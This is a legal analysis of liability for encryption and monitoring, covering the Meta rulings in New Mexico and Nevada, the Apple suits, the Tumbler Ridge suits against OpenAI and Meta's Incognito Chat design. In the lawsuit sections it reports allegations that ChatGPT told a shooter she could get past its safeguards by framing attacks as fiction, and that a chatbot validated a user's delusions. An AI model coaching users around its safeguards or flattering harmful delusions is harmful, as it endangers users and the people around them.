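Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the nuisance claim in May without a jury. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that belongs to the public in general, such as a factory polluting the air. Meta proposed the factory comparison to argue that a court may order a factory to stop polluting but not to close. Biedscheid adopted the comparison in *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), which New Mexico's First Judicial District Court issued on August 6. He treated the platforms as the factory and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as the pollution.

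New Mexico's nuisance statute applies only to someone who acts "knowingly", but the state's judge-made common law of nuisance has no such requirement. Biedscheid found Meta liable under both. As Zweifel-Keegan points out in *A view from DC*, Biedscheid's finding that Meta knew what it was doing was therefore not essential. Common-law nuisance is the clearest example of a claim that a company cannot defeat by not looking, because a court can order changes to a service that unreasonably harms the public even if the company did not know about the harm.

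Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment. He cut the state's proposed 15-year plan to five years. He also reduced the amount because other social media companies shared responsibility for the harm.

The state had asked him to prohibit end-to-end encryption for users under 18, so that Meta would no longer "blind" itself, as Raghavan and colleagues describe the request. He refused, but gave the state part of what it wanted:

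| Service | Order on encryption | The judge's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Meta may not bring end-to-end encryption back for five years | Meta had already stopped offering it |
| Facebook | No ban | Few New Mexico teenagers use it, and encryption may benefit people elsewhere |
| WhatsApp | No ban | It does not recommend people or content, and the privacy benefits outweigh any risk |

Biedscheid thought the greatest danger of exploitation came from software that recommends adults and teenagers to each other, and he did not find that encryption had caused the nuisance. Antigone Davis, Meta's head of safety, had drawn a similar distinction in 2019, when she warned that encrypting Messenger would be "far, far worse" than encrypting WhatsApp because Facebook helps pedophiles find children.

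Even so, the Instagram order stops a company from adding a privacy feature. But Biedscheid gave almost no reason for it except that Meta had already made the change. In March, shortly before the jury's verdict, Meta had announced that it would end optional encryption on Instagram, citing low use. Raghavan and colleagues suspect that the lawsuit influenced the timing. Because it is one trial judge's decision, the order does not bind other courts.

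Some of Biedscheid's other orders could also discourage encryption. Meta must improve its rate of detecting new abuse material by at least 5% by the end of the five years, which would be harder if it could read fewer messages. It must also have a person review every report of new material involving New Mexico users before sending it to NCMEC. Police had needed a warrant to open about 75% of Meta's reports in the state, because no employee had looked at the material. The state's complaint here was that Meta could have looked but relied on software instead.

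The judgment also covers Meta's AI chatbots. Biedscheid was unimpressed by Meta's surprise that teenagers had misused them, because he thought any company should expect such misuse. He ordered Meta to prevent users under 18 from having romantic or sexualized conversations with the chatbots, and to prevent adults from using them to simulate such conversations with a minor. Meta might be able to comply without reading chats, by training the model to refuse. It would have to comply this way where it cannot read the chats, as with its Incognito Chat.

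### Nevada: what a company says about encryption

Nevada attacked encryption more directly. In February 2024, the State of Nevada (2024) asked a court to stop Meta, within seven days, from using end-to-end encryption in Messenger for users under 18. It relied on the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and offered three theories:

1. Meta had made false or misleading statements about the safety of encryption.
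2. It had taken unfair advantage of users who could not understand the risks.
3. It had violated a Nevada law against willfully using encryption to conceal a crime or obstruct the police.

Judge Joanna Kishner heard two days of evidence in March 2024, but appeals and other disputes delayed her decision until July 2026. An investigator testified that police often need the contents of messages to identify suspects and other victims, and that families are sometimes too ashamed to hand the messages over. Nevada had received fewer abuse reports from Meta since encryption began, and Kishner saw no evidence of another cause. That finding rests on only about three months, when Meta was still introducing encryption.

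The same investigator agreed that predators could move to other encrypted services. Apple's iMessage has used end-to-end encryption since 2011. About 90% of the reports covered by the state's evidence came from companies other than Meta. But he thought Messenger was more dangerous than iMessage because strangers can first find children on Facebook and Instagram.

Davis testified that Meta spots suspicious accounts without reading messages by using about 60 signals, such as an adult trying to befriend many unconnected minors. She argued that preventing contact is better than detecting abuse after the harm has happened. But she accepted that losing the ability to scan messages could be called a "blind spot". Meta would learn that somebody had sent abuse material to a child only if the child reported it.

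Meta also explained why it had encrypted the service, which Aimster failed to do. Its head of product for Messenger said competitors already offered encryption and users had come to expect it. Davis said encryption protects teenagers from hackers who might steal intimate photos and use them for blackmail, though she could not name anyone in Nevada who had asked for it.

The most damaging evidence was the difference between a 2019 memo and a 2022 paper. Davis helped write the memo before a meeting between Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and NCMEC. It conceded that after encryption "we will never find all the potential harm we do today". Meta published the paper to inform the public about encryption, but Kishner found that it left out the specific risks to children that the memo described. Davis objected that parts of the memo were Meta's guess at what NCMEC would say. That is a fair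 point about the harshest lines, but it does not explain why the paper omitted risks that Meta evidently took seriously.

Kishner granted part of the state's request. According to the Nevada Attorney General's *Attorney General Ford Announces Win in Case Against Meta* (2026), she barred Meta from making false statements or omissions about the safety of Messenger's encryption for Nevada users under 18. Her order is preliminary and rests on a reasonable likelihood that Meta broke the law. The trial is due in early 2028.

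Meta could comply with this kind of order and keep encrypting messages by telling parents that it can no longer scan their children's messages for abuse. The relevant knowledge also differs from the knowledge at issue in *Luvdarts* or *Taamneh*. Nevada had to show that Meta knowingly misrepresented a general risk, and encryption could not hide that risk from Meta's own safety team.

The state's third theory would have been a much greater threat to privacy services. If a provider willfully conceals crime whenever it encrypts messages and expects some users to be criminals, nearly every encrypted service breaks the law. The better reading would require that the provider act with the purpose of concealing crime. Prosecutors could show that purpose in Phantom Secure's case because the company remotely wiped seized phones.

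Companies can also face legal trouble for overstating how private their products are. In May 2026 Texas sued Meta and WhatsApp over allegedly deceptive claims about end-to-end encryption, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Texas Attorney General lawsuit against Meta Platforms and WhatsApp* (2026). Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial* reports that a judge in a separate New Mexico case ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for false statements about how it handled users' data. An AI provider that advertises that it cannot read users' chats therefore has to be accurate about both privacy and safety.

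### Does Section 230 protect the decision to encrypt?

Meta argued in both states that Section 230 barred the claims because the harm came from messages and posts that other people wrote, but it lost each time.

The Nevada Supreme Court's *Order Denying Petitions*, issued in April 2026, held that the state was suing over Meta's own statements and its duty to design a reasonably safe product. The court was deciding only whether the case could proceed, so it took the state's allegations as true. In August, Meta asked the U.S. Supreme Court to review the decision, according to its *Certificate of Service* (2026).

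Biedscheid reasoned similarly, relying in part on *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), in which the Ninth Circuit allowed a suit over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged reckless driving.

This reasoning is convincing for deception claims, since Meta wrote its own public statements, but less so for a claim that encryption is itself a defective design. Snapchat's feature could encourage speeding regardless of what anyone posted, while encryption harms a child only through what someone else sends. The plaintiffs want the company to stay able to read messages so that it can find and stop harmful ones, which is close to the monitoring that Section 230 normally protects a company from having to do.

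Biedscheid seems to have had a similar difficulty with infinite scroll and autoplay. He thought they contributed to addictive use but declined to ban them, partly because of Section 230 and the First Amendment. He did not mention either when he refused to ban encryption.

In *Doe v. Twitter* (2025), two boys sued Twitter over sexual videos that their abusers had coerced them into making and that later appeared on the site. The Ninth Circuit allowed a claim that Twitter had failed to report the material promptly after learning of it, because reporting known material requires no monitoring. It also allowed a claim that Twitter had made it too hard for users to report abuse, but held that Section 230 barred other claims that attacked how Twitter dealt with users' posts. A provider that cannot read its users' content can meet the duties behind the two allowed claims, as long as it accepts complaints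 and acts on them.

### Apple: a company that could look

By default, Apple holds the keys to the photos customers store in iCloud, so it could scan most of them. In December 2022 it introduced Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that prevents Apple from reading a customer's photos. The suits against Apple are therefore mostly about its choice not to scan photos it can read, and only partly about its inability to read the rest.

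In August 2021 Apple announced software that would compare a digital fingerprint of each photo being uploaded to iCloud with the fingerprints of known abuse images. After about 30 matches, an Apple employee would check the images and report the account to NCMEC. Security researchers warned that governments could force Apple to search for other things, such as political material. Apple postponed the plan within weeks and dropped it in December 2022.

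In December 2024 a woman using the pseudonym Amy sued Apple in a federal court in California. A relative had abused her as a child and shared pictures of the abuse, and the police later found some of them in a stranger's iCloud account. Her lawyers identified 2,680 victims who might join the suit and estimated damages of more than $1.2 billion. Amy argued that Apple had designed a safer product and then chosen not to sell it. Plaintiffs in design cases often have to show that a safer alternative was practical, and Apple had described one in detail.

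Apple set out its main defenses in an earlier suit brought on behalf of a nine-year-old girl. It argued that Section 230 protects it from claims over what users store or send, and that product liability law does not apply to iCloud because iCloud is a service. *Doe v. Twitter*, which binds federal trial courts in California, should help Apple with the first argument, because scanning photos would require it to monitor users. The law is less settled on whether software counts as a product, which also matters for chatbots, as in the suits against OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

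West Virginia sued Apple in state court in February 2026, so the Ninth Circuit's decisions do not bind the judges there. The state pointed out that Apple made only 267 reports to NCMEC in 2023, compared with Google's roughly 1.47 million. It also quoted a 2020 message in which an Apple executive called the company "the greatest platform for distributing child porn". Apple replied that safety and privacy are both central to its work, and mentioned a feature that blurs nude images and warns children about them.

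The gap between 267 and 1.47 million shows that Apple looks much less than Google does, but federal law allows that. The state must therefore base any duty to look on its own consumer protection or product law. Even if it succeeds, an order to scan could raise the Fourth Amendment problem, since Apple would be searching photos because a government made it. Defendants in abuse cases would probably try to exclude whatever Apple found.

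### How the STOP CSAM bill would treat encryption

Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin reintroduced the STOP CSAM Act in 2025, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it that June. The bill would let victims sue providers that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promote or aid child sexual exploitation, and Section 230 would not protect providers from these suits.

Under the bill, offering end-to-end encryption or lacking the keys to decrypt messages could not be an independent basis for liability. But a court could still consider the encryption as evidence. The Supreme Court treated filtering similarly in *Grokster*, where failing to filter was not enough for liability but could support other proof of a bad purpose.

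The comparison is only partly reassuring, because recklessness is easier to prove than purpose. A victim could argue that a company consciously disregarded a serious risk if it encrypted its service after its own staff predicted millions of lost reports. The company would answer that the benefits to everyone else justified the risk. The bill would protect encryption better if it barred plaintiffs from using the decision to encrypt as evidence of recklessness but still let them rely on ignored complaints or advertising to abusers.

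### The case against liability, and the reply

The technology writer Mike Masnick made the security argument after the March verdict, in an essay quoted at length in Schneier on Security's *New Mexico's Meta Ruling and Encryption* (2026). End-to-end encryption protects billions of people from hackers, stalkers, abusive partners and authoritarian governments. Predators use it too, as they use the telephone and the mail. Masnick argues that if a company must answer in court for the few who misuse encryption, it will stop adding protections that help everybody else.

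Masnick also worries that when internal documents are used as evidence, employees who warn about a risk may be creating the proof that their company "knew and did it anyway". He expects corporate lawyers to conclude that "ignorance is safer than inquiry", and companies to stop studying the dangers of their products as a result.

Masnick is right about the incentive in deception cases, where a candid memo can prove that a public statement was knowingly false. But ignorance does not always protect a company, because one that never studies an obvious danger can still be negligent, and common-law nuisance does not require knowledge. Meta could also have reduced its risk in Nevada by publishing the substance of its memo.

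Child-safety advocates reply that scanning is sometimes the only way anyone learns about a victim, because children may be too frightened or ashamed to report abuse. NCMEC has warned that millions of incidents will stay hidden if companies encrypt without an exception for detecting child exploitation. The head of Discord, a chat service popular with teenagers, told senators in 2024 that the company could not meet its safety obligations if it fully encrypted teenagers' text messages.

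Much of this disagreement is about which services should be encrypted. Raghavan and colleagues suggest that companies could offer end-to-end encryption in separate messaging apps but not where minors can meet strangers. Meta already makes a similar distinction by not encrypting Messenger Kids, its version for children. This compromise fits the New Mexico evidence better than a general ban would, because it targets services where strangers can both find children and talk to them in secret. It would also preserve encryption for adults who use WhatsApp or Signal.

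A private chatbot does not fit neatly into this distinction. Like WhatsApp, it does not introduce children to strangers. But the child is talking to the company's own model, and what the model writes can harm the child even when no predator is involved. A provider that cannot read its users' chats would therefore have a good answer to the argument that encryption hides predators, but it would still have to show that the model itself was reasonably safe.

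## The Tumbler Ridge suits: an AI provider that did look

OpenAI can read what people type into ChatGPT, and in June 2025 its staff read some of what Jesse Van Rootselaar had typed. In February 2026 she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The families suing OpenAI in California rely heavily on what the staff saw. Not looking would have put the company in a better position on some of their claims, but not on others.

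### What OpenAI saw and decided

OpenAI scans ChatGPT accounts for misuse, including signs that someone is using the chatbot to further violence. Its systems flagged Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025, and the company banned it without referring her to the police, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

The conversations involved gun violence. The plaintiffs say that employees who reviewed them thought she posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. The complaint filed in April 2026 gives the number of these employees as twelve, while *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) gives it as two. OpenAI concluded that the account did not meet its standard for calling the police, which *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) quotes as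 an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. On February 10 she killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself. OpenAI says it learned of the second account only after the shooting, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

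The two sides disagree about how ChatGPT responded to her. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) describes Mother Jones reports that the chatbot told her she could get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical. OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. By its count, the chatbot refused her prompts over 1,800 times and suggested over 500 times that she seek professional help, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026).

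Later in February, OpenAI wrote to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, that it had changed its protocol for referring violent users to the police. In the letter, quoted by The Logic, the company wrote that it "would refer the account banned in June 2025" if it discovered the account today. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* now allows a referral even if the user has not stated the target, means and timing of an attack. Solomon said the company would also recheck older cases, though BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* notes that OpenAI did not specifically confirm this.

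The families would like to use the letter as an admission that the old standard was too lax. OpenAI can object under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which generally stops plaintiffs from using safety improvements made after an accident to prove negligence, so that companies are not afraid to make them. The rule may not cover all of the changes, because OpenAI dated them to "the past several months" and the shooting had happened only weeks earlier. If some came before the shooting, the families could ask why nobody rechecked the June account under OpenAI's new rules.

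### The lawsuits

On April 29, 2026, the families of seven people killed or injured in the shooting sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in federal court in San Francisco. They allege that OpenAI's leaders did not alert the police because doing so would have exposed how many violent conversations take place on ChatGPT, according to Reuters' *Families of Canadian mass shooting victims sue OpenAI, CEO Altman* (2026).

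Thirty more people who were present at the shooting sued in September, adding allegations that executives had put the company's image ahead of public safety. In Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026), OpenAI's Jason Kwon denies that global affairs head Chris Lehane took part in the decision about the police. According to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026), British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said OpenAI had brought on the new suits by walking away from mediation. The province and the local school district have also sued, and by November there were 41 suits.

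OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. It said local jurors were "best suited" to judge questions of local law and policy (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The individual plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who had reviewed the account worked in California. They also said that some families could recover little more than funeral costs under British Columbia's wrongful death rules.

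On November 18 OpenAI asked Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley to dismiss all the suits, arguing that it had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots. She had not ruled on that motion by early December. On December 3 she refused to keep Van Rootselaar's chats secret, allowing only narrow redactions of material such as advice about weapons.

In that order, Corley also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, which it had invoked, applies to ChatGPT. The Act is a federal law that restricts what a provider may disclose about its users' communications. If later courts hold that it does not apply to chatbots, providers will be freer to send chats to the police, and users will have less protection against disclosure for other reasons.

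### Did OpenAI have to warn anybody?

US law does not normally require people to protect strangers from someone else's crime. To get around this, Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In that case, a patient told his psychologist that he meant to kill a woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her. The patient killed her, and California's highest court held that a therapist who finds that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Stacey argues that ChatGPT played a therapist's role for some users, including Van Rootselaar.

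OpenAI answers that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. It could add that California's legislature has since limited the therapist's duty to serious threats that a patient communicates against a reasonably identifiable victim. OpenAI's current policy is broader than that duty because OpenAI may refer a user who has not identified any target.

In *Tarasoff*, though, the duty also applied to a therapist who *should* have recognized the danger by the standards of the profession. A provider under a similar duty could therefore not escape it by failing to notice the danger. But Stacey has to extend the case well beyond its facts, because a therapist knows the patient personally and is trained to judge how dangerous people are. OpenAI probably has the better argument on this point.

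The families could also argue that OpenAI took on watching for violence and did it carelessly. Courts usually accept this claim only if the carelessness increased the danger or somebody relied on the protection. Banning the account did not make an attack more likely, and people in Tumbler Ridge did not know anyone was watching.

Even if OpenAI had a duty to warn, the families would have to show that a warning would probably have prevented the attack. Canadian police had already visited the attacker's home over mental health concerns, and had once seized guns there and later returned them. OpenAI can argue that one more report might have changed nothing, though the families can answer that the police had never seen these conversations.

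Aiding and abetting is the weakest of the claims that depend on knowledge. Even if OpenAI's staff thought Van Rootselaar was dangerous, that does not mean they knew about this attack. OpenAI also banned her account, which is hard to reconcile with the culpable participation that *Taamneh* required.

### Claims about the chatbot itself

Other claims do not require anyone at the company to have read a conversation. Plaintiffs can argue that the company released a defective chatbot or tested it carelessly. According to Corley, "a central issue in these cases" is how ChatGPT responded to a user who had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems.

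The leading ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional personalities. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of Garcia's claims proceed. She treated the app as a product insofar as the claims concerned its design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, rather than the ideas its characters expressed. Her ruling did not depend on whether an employee had read Setzer's chats.

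Character Technologies and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026. No jury decided whether the app was defective, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) calls theirs the first suit of its kind against the company. Their law firm, Edelson (2026), lists claims including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and deceptive business practices. The Raines allege that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing of its GPT-4o model into a week to beat a Google launch. Encrypting the chats would not answer that allegation, because testing happens before a user types anything.

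The Raines allege that OpenAI's own software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm and that the company did not step in. But their design claim would not need this monitoring evidence as long as they had the chats, which his father found on Adam's phone.

People harmed by a user can also bring design claims. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. According to Courthouse News, the executor of her estate alleges that the chatbot "eagerly accepted every seed" of his delusions. In a related federal suit on behalf of Soelberg's estate, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss or pause the case on procedural grounds. The judge let it proceed without deciding whether ChatGPT was defective.

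California's product liability law is unusually favorable to plaintiffs in design cases. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the plaintiff shows that a design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. That resembles the burden Posner placed on Aimster. If a court accepted that a chatbot is a product and that the provider's inability to read conversations is part of its design, the provider might have to prove to a jury that the benefits of privacy outweigh the risks.

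### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 protects a service from most claims over information that someone else provided. The statute defines a provider of information as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it. A company whose model composes a chatbot's answer seems to fit that definition. At oral argument in a 2023 case about YouTube, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text would fall outside the protection.

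A company can reply that the user's prompt shaped the answer and that the model learned from other people's writing. This argument is reasonable when a chatbot repeats a passage the user pasted in, but poor when the chatbot offers new advice, because nobody else wrote that advice.

Courts have rarely had to decide the point. Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Conway to dismiss *Garcia*. But OpenAI raised it in *Raine* and also argued that Adam had misused the product, according to Particle News' *OpenAI disputes liability in teen suicide case*.

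Section 230 is also a doubtful defense to a claim that OpenAI should have called the police. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), two men used a networking site for models to find women, whom they then drugged and raped. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not bar a claim that the site's owner should have warned users, because the owner could have done so without removing or monitoring posts. The owner had allegedly learned about the men from an outside source. A provider that cannot read its users' chats could learn of a danger in the same way.

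Character Technologies relied mainly on the First Amendment. It compared Garcia's suit to dismissed suits over songs, films and video games that had allegedly led to suicides. The Daily Journal quotes Conway as writing that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech". She was ruling at an early stage and left room for the company to raise the defense again.

In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI now makes a similar comparison to books and video games. Even if the output is speech, some speech that helps people commit crimes is unprotected. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a contract killer had followed a murder manual, and the Fourth Circuit let the victims' families sue the manual's publisher. But that publisher, unlike OpenAI, had conceded for purposes of the case that it intended to help criminals.

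The free-speech defense is strongest against claims that ChatGPT should have said something different. It does little against the claim that OpenAI should have reported Van Rootselaar, because that claim concerns what its staff did with information they already had.

### Florida: when the provider says it could not have known

A woman has also sued OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which a gunman killed two people. She alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company says it had no way of knowing about the plan and no duty to warn anyone. OpenAI has a better defense on knowledge in this case than in the Tumbler Ridge cases, but not knowing about the plan did not prevent the lawsuit.

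Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI. He has filed a separate civil suit against OpenAI and Altman in Highlands County under state consumer protection law and common law, alleging that tens of thousands of children under 13 in Florida use ChatGPT. Rinkerman (2026), a law article on chatbot liability, describes the civil suit as the first by any state.

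An investigation may not lead to charges, and a criminal case would be difficult. To convict the company of aiding a shooting, prosecutors would normally have to prove that it intended the crime to succeed, and a model's output is weak evidence of what anyone at OpenAI intended. Proving willful blindness would not be enough, because it can substitute for knowledge but not for this intent.

### Would OpenAI be safer if it had not looked?

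If OpenAI had not scanned accounts, its employees could not have argued about Van Rootselaar, and the families could not quote them. Other companies may conclude that it is safer not to monitor. The table shows what would happen to each kind of claim if OpenAI had seen nothing and nobody had warned it.

| Claim | What OpenAI must have known | If OpenAI had seen nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to report her to the police | That she was dangerous, or perhaps that it should have realized this | Mostly disappears |
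| Aiding and abetting | That she was planning a violent crime | Disappears |
| Failure to keep a banned user out | That it had banned her and why | Disappears |
| Defective design | Nothing about her | Remains |
| Negligent testing | Nothing about her, only the risks that proper tests would have revealed | Remains |
| Negligent failure to monitor | That some users would foreseeably plan violence | Becomes the main complaint about the company's safety staff |

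The argument that a provider without knowledge has no liability is right about roughly half of these claims. It matters most for services such as Meta's Incognito Chat. The claims it rules out include the most emotionally powerful allegation, that trained staff saw the danger and managers overruled them. A jury would probably care about that allegation even when deciding a design claim.

But looking at users' content also gave OpenAI much of its defense. It can point out that it banned the account, and its figures for refusals and recommendations of professional help come from the chat logs. A provider without such records might face a few alarming screenshots from the user's phone and be unable to show what the other chats contained. Aimster was in a similar position when it could not show that anyone had used its service lawfully.

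Monitoring can also prevent attacks, and nobody sues a company over an attack that never happened. The lawsuits therefore involve only the failures, which makes monitoring look legally riskier than it is.

Providers' incentive not to look depends on what Corley decides about duty. If she holds that OpenAI had no duty to warn, providers will risk little by reviewing users' content. If she holds that the duty arises only once employees have read something alarming, providers would have a strong reason not to look, since a company could avoid the duty by dismissing its reviewers. If the duty also covers dangers that a reasonable provider would have found, a company would gain much less by not looking.

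### Can a decision not to monitor be negligent?

A plaintiff can plead it, using the same reasoning as the fraud victims' negligence claim. The plaintiff could add that scanning for violence is affordable and common in the industry, and cite OpenAI's practice as evidence against a competitor that does not scan.

Proving the claim is harder. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), a man died from fentanyl-laced heroin after finding a dealer through an online forum. The Ninth Circuit held that the forum's operator owed him no duty of care and that Section 230 also protected the operator. The operator had only provided a place for people to write to one another, and its software treated drug discussions like any others.

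A chatbot differs because the company's own model takes part in the conversation. If the model helped the user plan an attack, the plaintiffs can argue that the company added to the danger rather than merely failing to stop it. Courts are more willing to find a duty in that situation. But the claim then depends mostly on what the model wrote, and monitoring is one of several precautions that might have prevented the harm. A provider could answer that it had trained the model to refuse such requests, which protects people without anyone reading users' chats.

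A plaintiff must also prove what monitoring would have achieved. The Tumbler Ridge families can show that OpenAI's system flagged Van Rootselaar. Plaintiffs suing a provider that never scanned its users' content would have to show that a reasonable system would have flagged the user, that a reviewer would have called the police, and that the police would have acted in time. A negligence claim for failing to monitor is therefore possible but weaker than a claim that the model itself was unsafe.

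### Protecting providers that look

Congress has dealt with this incentive before. In 1995, a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as a publisher of its users' posts, partly because it moderated its message boards. CompuServe, which did less to control what appeared on its service, had escaped liability in 1991. Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, partly to stop services from being punished for moderating. One provision protects services that act in good faith to restrict access to objectionable material.

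That provision may help a company if a user sues over a ban, but it was not written for a company that bans someone and then tells nobody. The rules on child abuse material fit better, because they require a provider to report once it has actual knowledge and limit its liability for reporting. Copying them for threats of violence would clarify when companies should call the police, but companies would still have an incentive not to look, since those rules impose no duty to search.

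Another approach would be to follow California's law on therapists, which defines the kind of threat that triggers the duty and protects a therapist who makes reasonable efforts to warn the victim and the police. Lawmakers could give AI providers similar protection if they scan for threats, have trained people review the serious ones and follow a published standard for reporting. A provider that ignored its own standard would lose the protection. Looking for threats would then carry less legal risk than not looking, at least for claims about warnings. The protection would not affect claims about design.

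The Logic reports that Canadian ministers told OpenAI to change its safety protocols or face legislation as part of planned bills on privacy and online harms. Geist argues for more transparency from AI companies instead of more reports to the police.

His concern about privacy is well founded, because even an accurate scanner will flag mostly harmless people when attackers are rare. Suppose 500 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning attacks. A scanner that catches 90 attackers and wrongly flags only one in 10,000 other users would flag about 50,000 harmless people, including novelists and frightened teenagers. Human reviewers can clear most of these cases, but a company that faces liability only for failing to report will tend to send the doubtful ones to the police.

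Publishing the standard, the number of referrals and how often they proved useful would help lawmakers decide where to set the threshold, but it would not have settled whether OpenAI should have reported Van Rootselaar in June 2025. OpenAI cited an imminence requirement as its reason for not calling the police, so a reporting law that settled the question would need to cover credible threats even when the user has not given a time or place for the attack.

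## Meta's Incognito Chat: a chatbot its provider cannot read

Meta promised in *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026), published on May 13, that nobody except the user can read Incognito Chat conversations, "not even Meta". If someone planned a shooting in one of these chats, the victims' families could not accuse Meta's staff of reading the conversation and doing nothing. The service is for WhatsApp and the Meta AI app, and Meta was still rolling it out in August, according to TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026).

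Before Incognito Chat, Meta could read the questions people sent to its chatbot inside WhatsApp, even though WhatsApp encrypts messages between people. In *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, the law professors Christakis and Swire (2026) call the new service the biggest structural change in chatbot privacy in two years and argue that it could greatly reduce Meta's liability.

### One message, step by step

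Suppose a man asks the chatbot whether he can keep his house if he declares bankruptcy. His question goes through a system called Private Processing, which Meta (2025) first described as a way to summarize WhatsApp messages and suggest replies. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a technical paper that the company last updated in October 2026, explains the steps:

1. The phone gets an anonymous pass from Meta. Meta checks that it is dealing with a genuine WhatsApp user, but it cannot later match the pass to the person who received it.
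2. The phone asks for a connection through a relay that an outside company, Fastly, operates. Fastly can see the phone's internet address but not the contents of the request. It removes the address and forwards the request to Meta, which picks a server without knowing who is asking.
3. The server's processor sends the phone a signed fingerprint of the software running inside the TEE. The phone checks that another outside company, Cloudflare, has logged this software. If the check fails, the phone does not send the question.
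4. The phone encrypts the question with a temporary key that only the phone and the TEE hold. The TEE decrypts it, and the model writes an answer.
5. The TEE encrypts the answer and returns it. It does not write the conversation to a disk or keep it after the request.

Because the TEE keeps nothing, the phone must resend the conversation so far with each new question. TechRepublic reports that closing the app or locking the phone ends the session, and by default the messages then disappear from the phone too.

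Unlike a WhatsApp message between two people, an Incognito Chat exists briefly as readable text in Meta's data center, because the model has to process it. Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, described the system in WIRED's *WhatsApp Adds Meta AI Chats That Are Built to Be Fully Private*: "we're running a giant phone for AI and we don't have the passcode."

Meta can still see that an account has used the feature, according to WIRED. When the model needs current information, it writes a web search of up to 100 characters, which leaves the TEE in readable form. Meta does not link the search to the user, and users can turn searches off. For some features of Private Processing, the phone stops using the relay once it has a server, so Meta may then see the phone's IP address.

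### What users have to trust

Users have to trust the makers of the chips, Meta's programmers, and the two outside companies. Meta hired two security firms to look for weaknesses.

Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 issues, eight of them serious. In one case, the server loaded some settings after the processor had taken the software's fingerprint. A malicious insider at Meta could have used those settings to run code that copied every message to another machine, and the phone's check would still have succeeded. After breaking into a TEE once, an attacker could have exploited another flaw to reuse its signed fingerprint on a fake server indefinitely. Meta fixed all the serious issues before launch. It fixed 16 of the 28 issues completely and four partly, and gave reasons for not fixing the other eight, which were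 minor.

The other firm, NCC Group, reported 21 findings in *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025), of which Meta fixed 16. The most revealing was that Meta itself handed out the encryption key that phones use to reach it through the relay. Meta could therefore have given chosen users special keys and undermined their privacy without anyone else's help. Phones now get the key from Fastly.

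Bakos Lang and colleagues confirmed that the system kept no user data after processing. But they warned that users must trust Meta not to hide anything malicious in its unpublished software, and not to collude with Fastly or Cloudflare. Both companies have contracts with Meta and no obligations to WhatsApp's users, so their main reason not to collude is the damage to their reputations if they were caught.

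Both audits are older than Incognito Chat. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) dates its work to the first half of 2025 and covers only message summaries, and Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) dates its review to August 2025. They are good evidence about the underlying system but weaker evidence about the chatbot Meta later built on it. Matt Green, a Johns Hopkins cryptographer who advised Meta on Private Processing, told WIRED he was confident that it would keep conversations from Meta. But according to TechRepublic, the security firm Secorizon examined 40 sections of Cloudflare's public log in May and found that 30 had never moved past their first entry and the other ten had not been started. This casts doubt on how well outsiders could check the software at the time, though it does not show that Meta could read anything.

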